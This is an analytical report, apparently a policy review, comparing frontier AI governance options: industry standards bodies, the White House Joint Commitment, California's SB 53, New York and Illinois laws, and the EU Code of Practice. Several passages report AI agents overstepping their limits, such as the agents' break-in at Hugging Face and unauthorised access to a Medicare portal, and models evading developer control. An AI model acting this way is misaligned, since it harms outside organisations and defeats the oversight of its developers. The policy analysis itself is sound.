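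In its work on existing promises, a shared body could help most by giving developers common definitions for their thresholds. Developers have promised to act on "significant" uplift and "intolerable" risk without agreeing what those words mean. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has tried to provide common definitions through guidance. The planners want a body that is better able to put its standards into practice, possibly by testing models itself.

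They had not agreed on how much testing it should do. The US government's centre, CAISI, already evaluates frontier models, but some members of the working group thought it lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests. They wanted evaluations in addition to CAISI's, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

The planners had also not decided who the standards would cover or what the rules for membership would be. The authority would write the criteria for which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, but might apply the standards to them later if their models became capable enough.

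The working group had discussed candidates for senior positions, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was on a list of possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on its lists. Without a public supervisor, the authority's independence would depend largely on who runs it and whether its funders can remove them.

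Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order did not get enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang, who had both questioned new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

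This makes it harder to argue that companies must act because government cannot. In this case, three developers asked for a government role, the heads of two other companies opposed it, and the resulting plan was for a purely private body.

In early December 2026 the authority was still a plan. Its founders had hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. A person who had worked with the FMF doubted the authority would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

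### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Five days after The Information reported the plan, Zuckerberg and Huang signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. The other company signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All six companies already had frontier safety frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon also have such frameworks but did not sign.

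The document commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
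2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee on the board. Under this approach, a manager who wants to ignore a bad test result has to get past several groups of people, and the directors can't easily claim afterwards that nobody told them.

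A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write. Under the Joint Commitment, an auditor instead checks whether controls work as the company intends. The commitment's four points contain no capability threshold, level of acceptable risk or condition for halting a release, so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass its audit. METR's December 2025 comparison found that Nvidia's framework had no capability thresholds, and the four points do not require Nvidia to add any.

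Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The text leaves room for legislation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

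Two computer scientists at the University of Southern California disagreed about the result. Shri Narayanan thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety research. Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and pointed to recent hacking incidents by AI systems as a sign of what more capable models could do.

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on several dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, based on a White House statement.

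| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance | 31 January 2027 |

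These dates make the commitment easier to check, because by early January anyone can ask whether a company has named an auditor. But each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and the first auditors will probably start before the Standards Authority has certified any. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the published milestones do not include releasing the results. It is also unsettled how much the auditors will be allowed to see.

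The board review has the weakest wording, since the companies "will aim" to have a committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but writes that the consequences of missing one are unknown. The pledges remain voluntary.

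Companies signed two broader pledges in the same period. One was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but the pledge contains no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign it.

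The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December, after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, drafted the ten principles. The signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse writes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Both pledges express shared aims, but a developer could not use either to determine whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

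### How the plan compares with FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit. It uses its members' fees to write and enforce rules for brokers, watch the markets for manipulation and insider trading, license securities professionals and resolve disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). FINRA is an attractive model for AI companies because it shows that an industry can fund a specialist regulator that isn't a government department. But FINRA's power over its members comes largely from federal law.

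Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join FINRA. A brokerage that thinks a rule is too strict can argue against it, but it can't leave FINRA and stay in the same business.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member that breaks the rules. It can also bar individual brokers from working for any member firm. These penalties are effective because membership is compulsory. A firm that refuses to pay a fine risks expulsion, and an expelled firm can no longer legally deal with the public.

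The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, inspects FINRA's work, approves most changes to its rules and can amend the rules itself. A firm can appeal a FINRA penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision. American law therefore lets a private body punish companies, but only if a public agency supervises it.

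| | FINRA | Standards Authority (planned) | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Nearly all brokers dealing with the US public | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, usually with SEC approval | The authority | Each company, within four general points |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None set out | None |
| Public supervisor | SEC | None | A White House task force without legal power to enforce the pledges |
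| Who pays | Members | Probably the industry | Each company hires its own auditor |

The planned authority would be funded like FINRA and would also write shared rules, but it would have none of the features that let FINRA control an uncooperative firm. Hassabis's original proposal was closer to FINRA because it included federal oversight, although developers would have joined voluntarily at first.

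A voluntary authority can still acquire some power. If insurers, large customers or government buyers refused to use models without its approval, leaving it would become expensive. It could also publish the names of companies that fail to meet its standards. But these pressures are weakest when a standard matters most, such as when a developer has a model far ahead of its rivals' and the authority advises against releasing it. Customers will want the model badly, and the developer can leave the authority and sell it to them.

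FINRA also has an easier job. It regulates about 3,000 firms, so no single broker is likely to dominate it, and it can look for misconduct in trades that have already happened. A frontier AI body would depend on a handful of developers, three of which are creating it. It would have to judge in advance whether a new model might contribute to a kind of disaster that has never occurred.

### Could the large developers shut out their rivals?

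On 13 September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but complained about "who writes them, who gets to participate", and whose interests they protect. Cohere has its own interest, as a smaller competitor whose framework lacks several elements that METR looks for, but the worry is reasonable.

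A standard can exclude competitors without mentioning them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the required tests cost $5 million per model. They would add 0.1% to the cost of a $5 billion model, but 25% to the cost of a $20 million one. A 30-day review before release could also hurt a small company that needs revenue from its next model to pay its staff.

Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's involvement. A standard that required every developer to monitor users or withdraw a model after an incident would therefore rule out open release. That might be right for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but for less dangerous models the rule would mainly protect companies that sell access to closed ones.

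This has happened with electrical wiring, where a private association wrote an influential safety code. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wires, recruited many new members to the association to vote against allowing plastic conduit, and they narrowly won. The plastic may have posed real fire risks, as the steel companies said, but the US Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that their lobbying of the association was not immune from antitrust law.

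Defenders of the authority reply that it would cover only a few very capable models, so a start-up with a modest model would have nothing to submit. According to Axios, Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all want rules aimed at the small class of models that could create catastrophic or strategic risks, rather than a broad crackdown. The planners also expect Meta and many open developers to be outside the first round, which suggests that the planners are not trying to burden those rivals immediately.

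That reply answers part of the objection, but a company left out of the first round has little influence over standards that may apply to it later. Leaving it out also creates a safety gap, since an open model that reaches a dangerous level is harder to control than a closed one. An American industry body cannot compel foreign developers to join. Kahn (2026), in the July newsletter *A FINRA for AI?*, reported both growing support for the idea and the stir over Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

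It would be better to give outsiders a role in writing the standards from the beginning. The authority could publish draft thresholds, reserve seats for smaller and open-model developers, and base requirements on the danger a model poses rather than on how a company distributes it. Federal law requires FINRA to represent its members fairly and avoid unnecessary burdens on competition, and the SEC can reject FINRA rules that fail these tests. The Standards Authority could adopt similar principles, but a company it rejected would have no equivalent of the SEC to appeal to.

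### Antitrust limits on cooperation

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output especially harshly. They are usually more tolerant of shared technical standards, and weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. Among AI safety agreements, a common format for reporting incidents looks like a technical standard, while an agreement to delay the next generation of models looks more like a limit on output.

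This problem has already arisen. After Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will need to show that the companies made an agreement, because executives can share an opinion in public without making a deal. But even a weak case can make lawyers nervous about further meetings between the companies.

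Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one before working on safety. Whether they need a waiver depends on the kind of work. Companies can probably exchange information about a dangerous vulnerability or develop a shared biology test without much legal risk, and FMF members already share some information of this kind. A waiver would matter more if companies wanted to agree not to train models above a certain capability until safeguards improved. Hassabis's idea of a body that coordinates a slowdown is close to such an agreement.

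The Joint Commitment largely avoids the problem because each company controls its own models and hires its own auditor. But this design also sets no common limit, so a company that wants to stop at a dangerous threshold must do so without any assurance that its competitors will stop too.

FINRA's history suggests another defence against antitrust claims. In *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1975), a case involving FINRA's predecessor, the Supreme Court held that the SEC's extensive powers under federal law protected certain sales restrictions in the mutual-fund industry from such claims. A standards authority without public supervision could not use this argument, so losing the planned federal role may have left it with less legal protection as well as less credibility. An executive order might not have provided that protection anyway, since the SEC's powers came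 from Congress.

In *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026 by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the experts who responded opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which conversations the government considers safe, without giving powerful competitors a general licence to coordinate. Customers could still sue, however, and an agreed slowdown would remain the hardest kind of safety measure for the companies to adopt by themselves.

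## The case for company rules checked by public bodies

In September 2025 California became the first American state to require frontier safety frameworks by law. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, each large developer still writes its own rules but must publish and follow them, and the state can sue if it doesn't. Supporters call this approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request.

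Under this approach, companies write the rules because developers know their models better than any official does, which is the best argument for self-regulation. A public body also has legal power over companies that break their commitments, which is missing from both the Joint Commitment and the planned Standards Authority.

### The evidence dilemma

Supporters prefer this mixture because rules for AI are hard to time. AI changes so quickly that a rule made early may be wrong, and hard to remove once officials and companies have organised their work around it, but a rule made late may arrive after the harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". The study, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice.

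The White House commitments of July 2023 show how an early rule can go wrong. They applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 or Claude 2. If Congress had written that threshold into a licensing law, officials would now be licensing many ordinary products.

California has also heard the opposite argument, that waiting does harm. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, keep the ability to shut them down promptly, and undergo yearly outside audits (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Newsom vetoed it and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

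SB 53 lets legislators gather evidence before deciding whether to write more detailed rules. Shortly after Newsom signed it, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described it as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". People who dislike heavy regulation can support it too. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory disclosure is "the right starting point" because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the law because it leaves companies room to experiment. But the argument holds only if the evidence reaches officials and they can act on it in time.

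### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would be covered. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

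The duties concern catastrophic risks. Besides the scale of harm (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage), the law specifies the cause. The model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
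- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form. Its wording about human oversight leaves a gap, because a cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model through each step seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The framework must also explain how the company

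- incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice
- reviews its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- protects unreleased model weights
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- manages the risks of its own internal use, including a model that gets round oversight
- updates the framework and makes sure staff follow it.

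When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must say what kind of redactions it made and keep the unredacted version for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services non-public summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

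The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, also receives reports of critical safety incidents. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names.

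Companies may not retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

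This protection is strong, but it covers only the small group of employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow coverage to late amendments.

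Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, that maximum is 0.01% of revenue, and the publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

### How the law binds a company to its own threshold

An analysis for the California State Assembly said that SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The law sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, but it makes a company comply with its own framework, so the state can enforce a threshold that the company chose freely.

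Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers use the same test of how well a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. Company A promises extra safeguards for models that score 20% or more, and company B promises them for models that score 60% or more. Both then build models that score 40%. Company A would break the law if it released its model without the safeguards, but company B could release an equally dangerous model without them and still comply.

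Accusations against OpenAI are already testing this arrangement. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the company then assigned no tiers to its major releases, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of at least three violations.

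OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach, and had rated Astra at the highest level for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control. The dispute depends on which document binds the company. If a developer keeps one policy for its own decisions and another to comply with the law, readers need to know which of its promises a court could enforce.

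### The first year

The most serious incident in the first year of California's SB 53 was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the law's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the incident, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

The definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Legislators wrote the reporting rule for disasters, so it missed the kind of warning that might help to prevent one.

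The 15-day deadline has another weakness: it runs from the day the company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover attacks like the Hugging Face one, but the proposal is narrow, and the conduct it describes resembles the incident OpenAI had just been through.

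The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating the attack by then. He sent OpenAI a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and are not specific to AI. General law can therefore reach some conduct that the new reporting rules miss, but only after it has happened.

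Singer, Ziosi and colleagues found that risks which were hypothetical a year earlier had become "serious, documented concerns". Models had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and the researchers expect such incidents to become more frequent. They recommend that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate models. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly.

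The law's effect depends heavily on how officials carry it out. The study singles out the questions of which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how the state should sort incident reports. A framework that says only that the company "assesses biological risk" gives an official little to check, but one that specifies each test may be out of date by the time the next model is released, or may give attackers useful information.

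Several contributors have since joined organisations that the study concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, project adviser Dean Ball joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen joined the Office of Emergency Services. Chen's move brings some AI expertise to an office that needs it, but the state is recruiting from the same small group of specialists as the companies it has to check.

California has begun to strengthen checks on AI companies' rules. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law to certify independent organisations that review AI models, and then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Moses writes that the order asked agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors based inside companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. The governor set out the state's next steps in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even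 stronger* (2026).

On 7 December, California legislators introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill in *RTFB*, a detailed reading of it, arguing that it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start.

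### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it close to SB 53. The two laws now differ mainly in their regulator. New York's Department of Financial Services receives broad power to make rules as well as enforce them, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The department could therefore fill in details without a new statute. It has long experience of supervising banks and insurers, though not AI developers.

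New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But Botero and Zweifel-Keegan point out in *The new frontier* that New York's law lacks California's protections for whistleblowers.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's framework requirements. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. This partly solves a problem with public disclosure, where a company can redact an embarrassing test result and outsiders have no way to question the redaction. But the audit only covers compliance, so company B in the earlier example would probably pass.

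| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Main public bodies | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

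Legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to make a separate model for each state, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their laws as a de facto national standard. That standard is fragile because federal law can pre-empt California's SB 53, and Moses notes that a US Justice Department litigation task force is targeting the state's AI laws.

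### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it has no revenue test. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet these duties in practice, which the Act did not.

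Independent experts wrote the code's text, rather than the companies or the European Commission. In 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed 13 of them, many of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on risk assessment, and Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote the Carnegie study, was a vice-chair. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on companies' internal governance.

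Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society joined the process and could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and spring 2025. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which some civil society groups considered privileged access. These groups were also unhappy with the results. For example, the second draft required every developer to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third made this optional. Even so, the process gave outsiders much more influence than the consultations behind a company framework. Readers could compare the drafts, and the people who decided on the wording did not work for the developers.

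The final version appeared in July 2025, and its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must assess at least the four risks that later appeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. For each one, they must set measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must then explain what level of risk they would accept and why, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

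So in Europe, too, the company chooses the threshold. The chairs did not set a common number, but they required a company to justify its choice to a regulator in its framework, whereas SB 53 only requires it to describe how it defines its thresholds.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators, in addition to the company's own staff, to test the model. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception may matter a good deal while there are few qualified evaluators.

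Europe relies less than California on public scrutiny. Developers send the AI Office their full frameworks and a detailed report on each model, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

More than two dozen companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

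The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

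### Weak frameworks

A cautious lawyer might advise a developer in California to promise very little. A company can be penalized for breaking a commitment to a particular test at a particular score, but it is hard to prove that a company failed to "take appropriate measures." The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had promised tiers. If the state punished every missed detail, other companies might write vaguer frameworks, which would leave the public worse informed than under a purely voluntary system.

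Supporters of SB 53 reply that a company with a weak framework has to publish it for everyone to read. METR could count the companies without capability thresholds in 2025 because their policies were public. Journalists, customers and investors can make the same comparison, and legislators can use it to decide which promises to make compulsory. The spread of similar rules supports this reply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. Legislators are also building on the earlier law, as with Illinois's audit and California's plans for auditors.

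But California went further mainly because of the Hugging Face attack, which the state learned about without any help from SB 53. Transparency also comes slowly. Illinois's law was signed in 2026, but its audits begin in 2028, and California's register of AI auditors starts in 2029. Moses adds that California sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that more should follow SB 53. Their case for it as a first step is convincing if dangerous capabilities develop over several years, but much weaker if they arrive within months, because a published framework does not stop a company from releasing a model.

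The EU AI Act offers a better defence against a weak framework. A developer that set a risk tier far too high might follow its own policy fully and still break the Act, which separately requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks. However, the Commission would have to show that the developer had accepted too much risk, and the developer could answer that neither the Act nor the code of practice specifies how much risk is acceptable.

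### Changing a framework later

A company may also write a strict framework and loosen it when a threshold becomes inconvenient. SB 53 allows this, but a large developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The wording seems to allow a company to relax a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later, although it would have to publish its report on the model by the day of release. The justification must not be materially false or misleading, but it doesn't have to be good, and no official has to approve it.

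New York's amended act follows California's on this point, though New York's financial regulator could use its rulemaking power to ask for more, such as earlier notice. In Illinois, the yearly audit should make it harder for a company to abandon a commitment without changing its written rules. The audit offers little protection if the company openly rewrites those rules, since the auditor would then check the company against the new version.

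Under the European code, a signatory can revise its framework without permission, but it must send the AI Office the complete revised version within five business days of confirming it, with a record of what changed and why. The Commission can ask for the evidence behind the change. If the Commission concludes that the company no longer controls a systemic risk, it can order stronger safeguards or take the model off the European market.

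## The case for limits set by governments

The European Commission can take a model off the market, but it starts from a risk tier that the developer chose. Supporters of government limits want a public body to make that choice. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and other organisations in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. The groups asked for a law under which the government, rather than AI companies, would set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards".

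### Acceptable risk as a public choice

Biologists and security researchers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone carry out an attack. Deciding whether to release the model also requires judging how high that likelihood can go before the public should give up the model's benefits. Specialists can't work out that limit from their expertise, and two who agree on every estimate can still disagree about it.

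*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company accepts some level of risk every time it releases a model, whether or not it states the level. For example, it might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. Judging that risk tolerable requires weighing possible harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choosing how cautious to be under uncertainty. The paper treats these as normative questions, and an AI developer has no special authority to answer them.

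Most of the people exposed to the danger are not the company's customers. Nobody can opt out of an epidemic the way a patient can refuse a new medicine after hearing about its side effects. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australians had no vote on how OpenAI controlled its agents, and avoiding the company's products would not have protected the portal.

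Companies also have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from releasing a model and lose money from delaying it. Once a model is ready, this gives managers a reason to find its risks acceptable, which can affect even honest managers. Koessler and colleagues think that setting a risk threshold in advance helps to prevent such motivated reasoning, but a threshold that the company can rewrite gives only partial protection.

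In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) of California, who sponsors one of the bills now in Congress, compares AI with social media. Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves, and Schiff considers the result a failure. He also blames Congress for that failure, so a sceptic could ask why it would do better with a harder subject.

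Developers concede part of the argument, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants public debate about acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues go further, calling regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". But they also encourage companies to experiment with their own thresholds in the meantime, so their paper supports government limits more as a long-term goal than as an immediate replacement for company frameworks.

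The case for having government officials set the acceptable probability of a catastrophe is that the public can challenge their decision. Officials normally have to publish a proposed rule, answer objections and defend the result in court. Voters can also replace the politicians who appoint them, though few elections are decided by this issue. People who dislike a company's threshold have none of these remedies.

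### How aviation and nuclear regulators chose their numbers

Other industries have worked under public risk limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects any failure that would stop an airliner from flying on and landing safely to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues take this figure from the FAA's 1988 guidance.

European guidance on the equivalent rule, known as AMC 25.1309, explains where the figure came from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 system failures that could each destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them,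 which gives each failure a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

That calculation uses a known accident rate and assumes 100 failures. Public authorities made the value judgement that new aircraft should be at least as safe as old ones.

The manufacturer then has to show that its design meets the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if two independent computers fail in the same hour. If each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing in that hour, the chance that both fail is 1 in 400 million, which is too high. If better computers reduce each chance to 1 in 50,000, the chance that both fail drops to 1 in 2.5 billion, and the design passes. The manufacturer could instead have added a third computer. It is free to choose how to meet the limit but has no say in how many crashes are acceptable.

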